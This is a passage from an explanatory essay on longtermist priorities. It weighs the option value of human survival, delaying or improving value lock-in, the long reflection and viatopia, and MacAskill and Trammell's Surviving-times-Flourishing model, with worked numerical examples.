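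Later people could also use their options badly. Rozendal points out that a small group might be able to end humanity even when its future looked excellent. One commenter on the post called this kind of danger "option disvalue", giving the example of losing control and creating a worst-case future. Another expected that even a thoughtful humanity might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous happiness, or endorse very harsh punishments. This commenter imagined AI systems whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and that first spend a long time reflecting on whether to make them green or blue, which should not reassure anyone else.

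### What remains of the argument

None of these critics denies that survival has some option value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled someone who is 90% confident that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9 in arbitrary units, and estimated the option value at 0.07. If those beliefs follow a bell curve centred on zero, an option that always avoided bad futures would be worth about 0.22, so their estimate is about a third of the maximum, which is modest but not negligible. They warn that the estimate depends heavily on people's moral and factual views.

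Whether we have good reason to leave decisions to future people depends on why we are uncertain. A person might be fairly sure that future people will be kind and thoughtful, but unsure whether such people would want to create billions of happy lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this person has a good reason to let them decide. Someone who mainly doubts that future people will care about others doesn't have that reason. The objection is therefore stronger when bad futures would come from indifference or cruelty than when they would come from honest mistakes.

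Later people wouldn't have to share all our values to make better decisions by our standards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine that we care about only one thing, while future people care equally about that and two others. If they devote a third of their efforts to what we care about but are ten times as effective as we are, they achieve more than three times as much of it as we would.

They might also be able to repair a bad future without ending it. In the two-stage example, suppose correction turns a bad future into a good one worth 100 units. Survival then breaks even when $q$ is 20% instead of one third. If $q$ is only 5%, survival is still worth about −19 units, because correction happens too rarely for its higher value to help much.

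A bad society could still be likely to correct itself if its values aren't locked in. For example, factory farming causes terrible suffering today, but many people dislike cruelty to animals, and those who campaign against it may eventually win. Rozendal distinguishes between a society's ability to correct its mistakes and its motivation to do so, and the outlook is worst when both are fixed. A society that has only one may gain the other over the following centuries, unless its rulers or institutions can prevent that. A dystopia with locked-in values is therefore a much stronger example for the critics than a society that is behaving badly for now.

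Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so, for people whose moral views prioritize avoiding bad outcomes. Even after careful reflection, our descendants would still have some risk of terrible outcomes to reduce. They might discover something that changes how we think about those risks, perhaps in infinite ethics, which concerns how to compare infinite amounts of value. They might also be more likely to adopt optimistic moral views in worlds where the future is good by those views' standards.

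Bostrom's original argument is also broader than the one the critics attack. He wanted to prevent every existential catastrophe, including a permanent dystopia, to increase the chance that humanity would use its great powers wisely. Rozendal's criticism focuses on preventing extinction alone, which may save a future humanity that is powerful but unwise. A commenter on the forum post asked for a more specific title because the post doesn't show that increasing option value fails in general. Keeping a surviving civilisation open to correction might work very well.

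### Is trusting our descendants a judgement call?

Another objection is that nobody has enough evidence to say whether later people would improve the world. Preserving their options leads to a better universe only if they use those options well, and saying that they will is a prediction about the distant future. Some people who think we are clueless about the distant future say that trusting our descendants is just another arbitrary judgement. They would rather set long-term effects aside and do something with clearer near-term benefits, such as reducing the suffering of animals today.

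*The Train to Arbitraryland* quotes a general version of this objection by DiGiovanni, who argues that we are unaware of so many possible consequences of our actions that the expected values of any two actions are too imprecise to compare. Suppose, in the two-stage example, that our evidence doesn't favour any value of $q$ between 5% and 60%. Survival is then worth anything from −21 to +20 units, and we can't tell from the calculation whether it is good. A character in the dialogue replies that simplified hypothetical choices make the most radical versions of this view implausible, but concedes that nobody faces such choices in the real world.

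Uncertainty about the value of the future isn't enough to defeat the option value argument. On the strong form of cluelessness that Kruus considers, the distant future has an expected value of zero. But options are useful precisely when things could go either way. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 units, and later people bring a bad future to zero with probability $q$ but mistakenly bring a good one to zero with probability $e$. The value of survival is then

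$$V = 50(1-e) - 50(1-q) = 50(q-e)$$

This is positive whenever later people are more likely to end a bad future than a good one. If they act at random, $q$ and $e$ are equal and survival is worth nothing. So the cluelessness objection depends on the further claim that we have no reason to expect our descendants to do better than chance.

That claim is much harder to accept. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people who held back from settling space for altruistic reasons would be very unlikely to do so in exactly the cases where we would want them to go ahead. People who try to do good and can see how things are going should usually do at least slightly better than chance. But a slight advantage is worth little. If $q$ is 2% and $e$ is 1%, survival is worth half a unit out of a possible 50. And if bad futures are worse than good ones are good, as in the original example, $q$ has to exceed $e$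 by a wide margin before the expected value of survival reaches zero.

Waiting may also not produce the knowledge later people would need. Rozendal doesn't expect philosophers to settle their disagreements about the value of creating new people soon, because every known theory has implications that many of them find unacceptable. AI might speed up this work, and later people may have thousands of years to do it. But the argument assumes they will learn enough before they face irreversible decisions.

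### How correction affects both kinds of work

Whether people can correct mistakes later affects the value of both preventing extinction and shaping the future. If later people will fix bad values, survival is worth more and there is less need to get the values right today. The reverse is true if bad values are about to be locked in.

To compare the two effects, suppose again that a good future is worth 100 units, a bad one is worth −150, and each is equally likely if humanity survives. This time, correcting bad values turns a bad future into a good one, and $q$ is the chance that this happens. One project raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%. Another raises the chance that civilisation starts out with good values from 50% to 51%. The gain from the second project is $0.8 \times 0.01 \times (1-q) \times 250$, because better values make a difference only if humanity survives and wouldn't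 have corrected the bad ones.

| Chance of correcting a bad future | Value of survival | Gain from the survival project | Gain from the values project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −25 | −0.25 | 2.0 |
| 10% | −12.5 | −0.13 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 87.5 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.0 | 0 |

The two projects are equally good when the chance of correction is about 69%, but this threshold depends heavily on how bad the bad future is. If that future were mediocre, worth +10 units, survival would be good even without correction, and the survival project would be better whenever the chance of correction was more than about 15%. The two effects would still go in opposite directions, so people can care about correctability without believing that survival might be bad.

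The chance of correcting mistakes depends heavily on how long people have before lock-in. Suppose a society with bad values has a 5% chance of correcting them in each decade until lock-in. Its total chance of correcting them is about 10% if lock-in is 20 years away, and about 92% if lock-in is 500 years away. A difference in timing alone could therefore move the same society from near the top of the table to near the bottom.

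Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour work to prevent extinction partly because it seems more urgent. We know of specific dangers this century, whereas many attempts to improve values could wait, and their effects are harder to predict. They don't know how large these differences are, and they caution that someone may still discover very effective ways to shape the future. The urgency argument is convincing if later generations will have plenty of time to improve their values. It is much weaker if MacAskill is right that lock-in this century is more likely than extinction, because people who put off improving values might then miss their chance.

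Values can change without improving. Suppose there is a 90% chance that later people will discard the values they inherit, but the new values are no more likely to be good than the old ones were. The values project then gains only 0.2 units, just as it would with a 90% chance of correction. But survival is still worth −25 units, rather than the +87.5 it would be worth with correction, because bad values replace good ones as often as good ones replace bad. Someone who expects today's efforts to improve values to have little lasting effect therefore has a reason to doubt future-shaping work, but they would also need to believe that values will tend to improve before they had a reason to think survival is more valuable.

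People could also try to raise the chance of correction directly. In the table's example, raising it by one percentage point gains 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 250 = 1 unit, whatever the initial chance. When correction is unlikely, this is half as much as the values project gains. But people could do this without knowing which values are right, as long as they could make correction more likely in societies that start with the wrong ones.

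## Should lasting decisions be postponed?

Someone who doesn't know which values are right can still try to stop anyone from making values permanent too soon. *Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes between changing the timing of a lock-in, usually by delaying it, and improving a lock-in that is going to happen anyway. Delay requires no view about what the future should contain, while improving a lock-in usually requires some view. But spreading power widely or encouraging moral debate requires much less agreement than promoting an ideology.

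Bringing a decision forward can make sense if today's decision-makers are better than their likely successors. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that democracy is more widespread now than we should expect if history ran again. If so, a long delay might move decisions from democracies to dictators.

### Ways to delay lock-in

The simplest way to delay lock-in is a reauthorisation clause, under which a law or treaty lapses after a set period unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson argued for something similar in a letter to James Madison, saying that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary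 start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

He recommends these clauses most strongly for the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources, because nobody yet knows enough to decide either question well. A clause could also require a review after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. If AI systems did centuries' worth of thinking in five years, a review after 20 years would come far too late.

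A reauthorisation clause makes a rule lapse if people can't agree to renew it. This ends bad rules that would otherwise survive a deadlock, but it can also end good ones. If a treaty protecting digital minds came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 90% chance of passing each time, it would have only a 59% chance of surviving five renewals.

A temporary ban on claiming space resources would postpone a much larger decision about who controls them. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use are even further away. MacAskill expects that without an agreement, whoever seizes these resources first may keep them indefinitely. He suggests starting the ban only when AI has begun to speed up its own development dramatically,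 or when the space economy has reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. New treaties could also make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. Governments don't take such proposals seriously at present, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely within 10 to 30 years, but for the same reason they would expect to give up little by agreeing now.

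Slowing down AI development would delay many lock-ins at once. But if either the United States or China slowed down, the other might speed up. MacAskill is somewhat hopeful because neither government would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, and each would probably find out quickly if the other cheated. They could therefore start with small, visible limits, such as a cap on new power stations each year, with each side continuing only as long as the other did.

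### Ways to improve lock-in

Most proposals for improving lock-in aim to prevent one person or group from controlling it. Several countries could develop AGI together, or one country could divide control of it among several companies and branches of government. Armies could buy AI from more than one supplier, and developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Allies of the United States could strengthen their position in the computer chip supply chain to gain bargaining power while AI is advancing fastest.

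Distributing power can conflict with delay. A country needs a large lead over its rivals to pause without falling behind, but such a lead could also allow its government to dominate the world. MacAskill therefore prefers a lead held by a coalition of democracies or by one country where power is widely divided, or a fully global project. These arrangements reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because a coalition's members have to agree before it can pause.

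Moral debate before an irreversible decision could improve that decision, whoever makes it. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* argues that people should debate ethics at length, with help from superintelligent AI philosophers, before anyone settles space in pursuit of some goal. How people make collective decisions also matters. Researchers have known for decades that plurality voting, in which each voter names a single candidate, represents opinion poorly, but hardly any major institution has adopted the methods they recommend. Changing the voting system changes who has power, so people who benefit from the old system resist the change. A new world institution that started with plurality voting might keep it for a very long time.

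MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined these proposals in depth and expects many to turn out to be misguided or even harmful. They are things to try, but it isn't yet known whether any would work.

### The long reflection and viatopia

The most ambitious proposal for delay is the long reflection, an idea associated with Ord and MacAskill. EA Forum's *Long reflection* explains that humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything ambitious and irreversible with the universe's resources. Suggested lengths range from centuries to a million years. In 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is only a thousandth of a per cent of a billion years. *For A Deep Reflection* defends the core idea as modest, since it is only that people should think carefully before making decisions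 whose effects will last billions of years.

MacAskill now prefers a broader concept, viatopia. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes this as a society that isn't yet ideal but is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. More precisely, a viatopia's expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible future. MacAskill compares it to high ground, which lost travellers know to seek before they know where they are going.

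Viatopia is meant to avoid two mistakes. One is to choose a final destination and aim for it, as utopians do, although earlier generations' utopias often look horrifying today. The other is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives people no way to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so that people can become wiser first. Someone aiming for viatopia would instead try to secure things useful for almost any good future, such as peace, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and a habit of reflecting on values.

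A long reflection is one possible viatopia, but a society could qualify as one without qualifying as the other. A society with a 60% chance of reaching the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would pass the numerical test for a viatopia, but it would be far too dangerous for the long reflection, which is supposed to begin only after people have made extinction very unlikely. A perfectly safe society could spend 10,000 years in a long reflection and still be likely to reach a bad conclusion, in which case it would fail the test. The test also doesn't require a society to keep its options open. A society that had already fixed values leading to 60% of the best feasible value would pass, although MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible.

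### Who would enforce the waiting?

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could become safe without first making the decisions that the reflection is supposed to consider. For example, ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either would be a momentous and possibly irreversible political choice. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection describes a more general version of this objection. If every large reduction in risk closes off some options, humanity can't finish making itself safe before it begins to reflect.

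Stocker also thinks that people would have strong reasons to break the agreement. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that it would not want to wait for the reflection to finish. And the more likely others are to break the agreement, the less anyone gains by keeping it. If 200 governments and companies each had a 0.1% chance per year of launching a settlement mission, the chance that nobody launched would be about 82% over one year, 14% over ten years and practically zero over a century. A reflection of 10,000 years would have an even chance of lasting only if the total risk of a breach were below about one in 14,000 per year. Stocker concludes that preventing breaches for that long would take authoritarian institutions, which might then control the reflection.

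*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes starting much smaller. The leading country could pause AI development for one month, then decide whether it needs another. Or it could invite every country to a month-long constitutional convention, which might adopt a constitution for one year and renegotiate it afterwards. This reverses lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. People would instead use each short pause to decide whether they needed a longer one, with better information and AI advice each time.

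The analogy isn't exact because, as Jacob Watts pointed out in a comment on the proposal, rulers who want power will go on wanting it, while people who agree to a pause may change their minds. The pauses will grow longer only if reflection persuades people that they need more of it. Watts also noticed that a series of constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer could be a gradual slide into lock-in. That depends on whether each renewal is a real choice. For example, nobody else could refuse the third renewal if the convention's members controlled all the armies by then.

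Another commenter expected supporters of rapid technological progress to see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one. They would be partly right, because the proposal is designed to make a long pause possible. This may make the first month harder to obtain.

### Would reflection lead anywhere?

Stocker doubts that there is a single answer to find through a long reflection. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that good values could be incompatible. Classical and Christian ideals have coexisted for two thousand years, but no one has built a state that fully satisfies both. If the best ways to live conflict, people could debate for ten thousand years and understand the conflict better without resolving it.

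This would still be useful. People who knew exactly where they disagreed might find a way to divide resources or live together that each side could accept, and they could avoid outcomes everyone considered terrible. Viatopia doesn't require agreement on values as long as people can reach good outcomes without it. Stocker's objection is much stronger against MacAskill's 2018 hope that very well-informed people would converge on the correct moral view.

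The people reflecting might also have blind spots that more time wouldn't remove. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. Stocker suggests that if a civilisation depended on trillions of AI workers, its philosophers might be slow to recognise that those workers mattered morally. *The Long (Self-)Correction* similarly argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, and that correcting those flaws will be a long process that may fail. On this view, a lack of time to think isn't humanity's main problem.

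Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restricting physical progress while lasting decisions are postponed would undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. This seems plausible if the restrictions cover most new technology, since people discover many of their mistakes through experiments and practical failures. A ban only on settling other star systems would leave far more room for this kind of learning.

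### How long would it take?

Estimates of how long the reflection needs to last have fallen from thousands of years to perhaps months, because superintelligent AI could think so quickly. Stefan Torges argued in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, November 2026) that the shorter estimates confuse learning with what Torges calls becoming. Learning means coming to believe more truths, and becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. AI can greatly speed up learning but can do much less to speed up becoming.

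Suppose an AI system simulates a wiser version of a man who wants revenge and tells him that he would eventually give it up. He still wants revenge, because hearing the result doesn't give him the experiences that would have changed him. Different ways of simulating a wiser self may also lead to different results, and he would then have to decide which to trust. He could hand the decision to an AI system, but he would still have to choose between one that acts on his present values and one that acts on the values he would come to hold.

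Torges therefore thinks that the reflection can take months only if people hand nearly all of it to AI. Letting AI do the learning seems reasonable once it has proved reliable. But if AI also went through the personal changes that reflection brings on our behalf, control of the future would go to versions of ourselves that had changed for thousands of years in ways we never experienced, and their plans might seem alien to us.

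Torges accepts that AI could speed up the discovery of objective moral truths, if there are any. Torges also accepts that becoming would be unnecessary if understanding those truths were overwhelmingly motivating by itself, though few people think it is.

This is a good argument against expecting humanity to finish reflecting in a few months. It doesn't show that the wait has to last 10,000 years, since Torges says that becoming takes place over a human lifetime, or arguably generations. People can also agree to leave a question open before they finish reflecting on it. For example, they might need only months to agree that nobody should own other galaxies yet, even if they need decades to decide who should.

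### What openness costs

The longer a decision stays open, the longer people remain exposed to whatever the decision would have prevented. Suppose that fixing civilisation's values today would lead to a future worth 40 units. With unlimited reflection, the value would rise to 80, and half of the remaining gain arrives every 35 years. Suppose also that there is some risk of extinction each year during the wait, and none afterwards. The expected value of waiting is then as follows:

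| Extinction risk per year while waiting | No wait | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40 | 59 | 61 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 40 | 65 | 74 | 72 | 29 |
| 0.001% | 40 | 65 | 74 | 79 | 72 |

If the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year, waiting about a century is worthwhile, but waiting a thousand years is far too long. Even at 0.01% a year, waiting 10,000 years is worse than deciding immediately. This explains why Ord and MacAskill want to reduce existential risk before the reflection starts. But the table is biased against waiting because it assumes that lock-in ends all extinction risk. If the risk were the same before and after the decision, it would be no reason to decide sooner.

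Competition could erode good values while lasting decisions are postponed. If people who take part in the reflection hold back from using certain technologies, those who refuse to take part may grow faster. A group that starts with 1% of the world economy and grows 0.1% a year faster than everyone else would have more than 99% of it after ten thousand years, without anyone having chosen that result. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if evolutionary processes permanently erode everything of value.

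Selection doesn't always favour bad values. Countries that are pleasant to live in attract migrants, and wealth helps in many kinds of competition. *Beyond Existential Risk* also predicts that future people will understand these evolutionary forces well enough to work together to prevent them. But preventing them for thousands of years would require durable limits on what groups can do, so people who want to keep the world's values open to change may have to make some rules permanent.

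Openness also puts moral progress at risk. Suppose a society that has abolished slavery has a 1% chance of bringing it back each century, and a society with slavery has a 50% chance of abolishing it each century. In the long run, slavery would be legal about 2% of the time, or 20,000 years in every million. Fanatics might also take control of a society while it waited and lock in their own values.

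### A permanent ban on torture

A permanent ban on torture seems like a good example of beneficial lock-in. Almost everyone who reflects on torture condemns it, so later people are unlikely to discover that the ban was a mistake. The ban would also leave them free to change nearly everything else, and it would protect critics whom a government might otherwise torture into silence.

A permanent ban on torture that was written to protect human beings might exclude digital minds forever, and they could eventually outnumber humans. Suppose an ordinary ban, like the abolition of slavery, would not be in force 2% of the time, but people would soon extend it to any victims it had left out. A permanent ban would never lapse. But if there were a 5% chance that its wording forever left out a group as large as the one unprotected when the ordinary ban lapsed, the expected amount of legal torture would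 be two and a half times as high as under the ordinary ban.

Allowing later people to extend the ban to new victims but never to narrow it would avoid most of this problem. Even then, somebody would have to decide what counts as torture, since painful medical treatment can resemble it. A permanent ban would also need a permanent enforcer able to inspect every computer on which someone might torture a digital mind, and an enforcer that powerful could suppress much more than torture. Locking in the ban is therefore much less dangerous than locking in the government that enforces it, but it may be difficult to lock in only the ban.

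### A permanent rule that rules can be changed

A society could try to avoid lock-in by fixing only people's freedom to change the rules. If that rule can itself be changed, a majority can repeal it and make every other rule permanent. Making it unchangeable is better, because the only freedom people then lose is the freedom to take away their successors' choices. But this is still a lock-in, and it conflicts with a permanent ban on torture, because every other rule must remain open to change.

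Joshua Stein raises a related problem in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book. He agrees that keeping possibilities open is the most prudent way to respect future people, but points out that openness is itself a controversial value that they may regret. They might find something worth settling for good and be angry that we prevented them. A reader of Forethought's essay on viatopia hoped for the opposite, a society that never treats any answer as final, because people might otherwise commit themselves to a vision that seems excellent to them but is narrow. That reader's worry seems more serious, because a generation can keep a good rule by renewing it each time it comes up, but can do nothing about a bad rule that is permanent. Renewal won't protect people, though, if a later generation wants to bring back torture.

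The amendment procedure matters as much as whether the rules can change. If an amendment needs the consent of all 200 countries, and each has an independent 90% chance of supporting it, it has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. If a simple majority is enough, one bad election could remove everyone's protections. And if an AGI enforces the rule, it has to judge whether a vote was free or whether somebody manipulated the voters, so its understanding of a free vote would be fixed even if the rules could be amended.

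### What can be fixed without ending correction

Later people can correct a mistake if they are able to notice it, free to object and powerful enough to act. A fixed rule does relatively little harm if it leaves all three conditions intact. The table applies this test to several kinds of lasting decisions.

| What is fixed | Can later people notice a mistake? | Can they correct it? |
|---|---|---|
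| A treaty with an expiry date | Yes | Yes, by not renewing it |
| An amendment procedure with a moderate threshold | Yes | Yes, except for the procedure itself |
| A ban on torture that people can extend | Yes | Only by extending it |
| Ownership of every star system | Yes | Only if the owners agree |
| One ruler's values, enforced by AGI | Perhaps | Only if the ruler agrees |
| The values of everyone who will ever live | Probably not | They have the power but not the wish |

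Having AGI enforce a decision doesn't always prevent people from correcting it later. Forethought's essay on persistence suggests that some AGI-enforced treaties would benefit both sides by preventing war or economic conflict, and that these treaties needn't last indefinitely. If such a treaty expired after 30 years and the system enforcing it shut down at the same time, people could have reliable peace for that period and then reconsider.

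Locking in a way of thinking may also be safer than locking in a conclusion. MacAskill argues that developers have more room for error when they try to give an AI system a good method of moral reasoning than when they try to give it good moral values. A system with a slightly mistaken method might correct it, while a system with slightly mistaken values is more likely to preserve them. In a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog would go further and hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect.

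If that reflection went wrong, however, people might no longer be able to correct it. They could if the AI systems accepted human correction, but systems that always did so might have to give up a better moral view when told to. MacAskill acknowledges this conflict. He also expects companies to prefer AI systems that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy, so the systems are unlikely to reflect well or be open to moral argument by default.

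Values can become fixed without any law or ruler. MacAskill expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, because the companies profit from owning the systems. If most minds were eventually digital and their makers had removed any wish to object, everyone would still be legally free to change how society treated digital minds, but the digital minds themselves, who would have the most reason to demand a change, would never ask for one.

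## How the two kinds of work compare at the margin

The arguments so far mostly concern how much is at stake in extinction and in bad lock-in. A donor choosing between two research projects also needs to know how much difference a little more effort on each would make.

### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell offer a simple model for this choice in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They approximate the expected value of the long-term future as

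$$V \approx S \times F$$

$S$, for Surviving, is the probability that civilisation avoids a near-total loss of value this century. $F$, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. If $S$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the value of the best feasible one.

A near-total loss is an event before 2100 that practically guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, the value of total extinction. An AI takeover that leads to a future worth 0.05% of the best feasible one counts as a failure to survive, but one that leads to a future worth 2% counts as survival with very little flourishing. A future of mass suffering is also far from zero, so it counts as survival and lowers $F$. The model assumes that $F$ is positive overall, since otherwise raising $S$ would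 do harm.

MacAskill and Trammell also assume that nobody today can change the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance multiplies the value of every option equally, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The assumption may be wrong for some projects. Better international institutions, for example, might go on preventing catastrophes for centuries, and the model leaves out that benefit.

Because the value is the product of $S$ and $F$, raising either by the same proportion is equally good. Raising $S$ from 80% to 80.8% makes the future 1% more valuable in expectation, and so does raising $F$ from 10% to 10.1%. A percentage point is therefore worth more when added to the smaller number. An extra point of $S$ adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the value, while an extra point of $F$ adds 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, or eight times as much.

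The gap is wider if each project instead removes 1% of the shortfall from 100%. The shortfall is 20 points for $S$ and 90 points for $F$, so the projects would raise $S$ by 0.2 points and $F$ by 0.9 points. The gains are 0.0002 and 0.0072, the second 36 times the first. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* makes the same comparison for solving each problem completely. Eliminating the risk of a near-total loss would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. Raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

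Each figure in the last two columns is the gain from improving $F$ divided by the gain from improving $S$ in the same way. These ratios vary greatly with the starting estimates.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Ratio for one extra percentage point | Ratio for cutting 1% of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

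MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher ratios and, allowing for their uncertainty, think poor futures are around 100 times as large a problem as not surviving. Poor futures are the larger problem only if $S$ is higher than $F$. Someone who thinks civilisation has a 30% chance of surviving but would then achieve 60% of what is possible should value a point of $S$ twice as much as a point of $F$. That person probably believes good societies converge, or accepts something close to Dichotomy.

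These ratios measure how much room there is for improvement, not how effective actual projects are. Suppose physicists discovered that the best feasible future was ten times as good as anyone had thought, but that the future we should expect was no better than before. $F$ would fall from 10% to 1%, and the ratio for cutting 1% of the shortfall would rise from 36 to 396. But no project would have become more effective, since a campaign that made the future 1% better before the discovery would still make it 1% better afterwards.

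So to compare the two fairly, we have to ask how much a given amount of money would change each number. If $1 million would raise $S$ from 80% to 80.08%, it makes the future 0.1% more valuable. Spending the same money on shaping the future is better only if it raises $F$ from 10% to more than 10.01%. Nobody has a way of measuring that increase, which is 0.01% of the value of the best feasible future.

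### If the improvement might not last

A reform can raise the value of the next century without changing the long-term future at all. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that a project would raise $F$ by $d$ if its effects lasted, and that they last with probability $L$. If they don't last, the project makes no long-term difference. Its expected gain is $S \times L \times d$. A project that raises $S$ by $s$ gains $s \times F$, so the two are equally good when

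$$Ld = \frac{sF}{S}$$

If $S$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%, the right-hand side is $s/8$. If both projects aim for a one-percentage-point improvement, the future-shaping project is better only if its effects have more than a 12.5% chance of lasting. The table shows the future-shaping project's gain divided by the survival project's gain.

| Chance that the improvement lasts | S = 65%, F = 50% | S = 80%, F = 10% | S = 99%, F = 1% |
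|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 | 8 | 99 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 4 | 50 |
| 12.5% | 0.16 | 1 | 12 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1 |

The norm about digital minds in the earlier example had a 54% chance of lasting until a lock-in 20 years away, but a 5% chance if lock-in was a century away. With the estimates in the middle column, promoting the norm would be about four times as good as the survival project if lock-in was 20 years away, and less than half as good if it was a century away. People who disagree about how long values can last will therefore often disagree about which project to fund, even if they agree about $S$ and $F$.

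The calculation is slightly unfair to future-shaping work because it assumes that averting a catastrophe always has its full effect. If half of the catastrophes averted this century would soon happen anyway, the future-shaping project would need only a 6.25% chance of lasting.

### How neglected is each problem?

An extra dollar usually does more good on a problem that has received less money, because earlier funders will have taken the best opportunities first. If progress depends on the logarithm of total spending, each doubling of the budget buys the same amount of progress. An extra million dollars then buys about ten times as much progress on a problem with a budget of $10 million as on an equally difficult one with $100 million.

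MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, counting both money and labour. They expect the difference to persist because people don't want to die. As the dangers of AI and engineered pathogens become more obvious, governments and voters should become much more willing to fund efforts to reduce them. Hardly anyone has a comparable personal interest in who owns other galaxies, or in whether a misaligned AI that killed everyone would create a slightly better civilisation.

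MacAskill and Trammell estimate this untapped demand from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to measure how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. It is about $10 million per life. A 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly 335 million Americans saves 335,000 lives in expectation, so by this measure it is worth more than $3 trillion to Americans. (MacAskill and Trammell say only that it is over $1 trillion.) They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they do expect people's desire to reduce the risk to lead to at least some spending.

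In *The Value of a Statistical Life is not a good metric* (2025), Chris Clay objects that governments don't value lives consistently. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.2 million per life, yet the average fine for a workplace death is $12,000. Clay suspects the official figure mainly limits what agencies have to spend before they can say they have done enough. If so, it is weak evidence of what citizens want.

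The workplace fine is a poor alternative because it is a penalty after a death, not a price anyone pays for safety. Valuing lives at $12,000 would make the same reduction in risk worth about $4 billion to the whole United States. A commenter on Clay's post suggested a more sensible comparison with Britain's health service, which will pay around $50,000 for an extra year of life, or perhaps $3 million for a whole life. At that price the reduction would still be worth about $1 trillion, so the exact figure doesn't matter much. Clay's objection is stronger against the prediction that people will act on this desire, because governments that would supposedly value protection from pandemics at trillions of dollars spend very little on it now.

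Whether future-shaping work is neglected also depends on what counts as such work. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where people explained their votes during the debate week, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that everyone has a reason to worry about extinction but few people think about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another participant replied that the political left, environmentalists, libertarians and nearly every other political movement want to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller agreed but said these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years.

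The example of autocracy shows how both could be right. Many people oppose it, but Forethought notes that very few work on preventing military coups that use AI. Longtermists also give this work little attention. Commenting on Hutchinson's post in May 2026, MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power.

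Some work looks neglected because nobody opposes it. Almost nobody is trying to control the governance of other star systems yet, so a sensible proposal might meet little resistance. But people who see future-shaping work as a way for one group to impose its values on everyone else would expect resistance as soon as the work began to succeed. A project that looked neglected could then turn into a difficult political fight.

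### How tractable is each problem?

MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case for future-shaping work fails, the reason is probably tractability, which is how much progress extra effort produces. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, and call this their least certain estimate.

The public indifference that makes a problem neglected can also make it hard to solve. Showing people how likely a pandemic is may be enough to get more money for prevention, because they already want to live. But persuading them to care about the welfare of digital minds means changing what they want. They may also have selfish reasons to refuse, since giving AI systems rights could deprive them of a lot of cheap labour.

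People can often reduce the risk of extinction without anyone else's cooperation. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for research into ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. A company can spend more on alignment research. But deciding who owns space resources, or what rights AI systems have, usually requires regulation and sometimes international agreement.

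Also, some of the questions will arise only after AI has begun to transform the world. By then, AI systems may do most of the thinking about them, and today's proposals may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think this often greatly reduces the value of early work, but that such work can be worthwhile even after a 90% reduction. With $S$ at 80% and $F$ at 10%, a 90% reduction lowers a ratio of 8 to 0.8 and a ratio of 36 to 3.6, so early work still beats survival work on the second ratio but not on the first.

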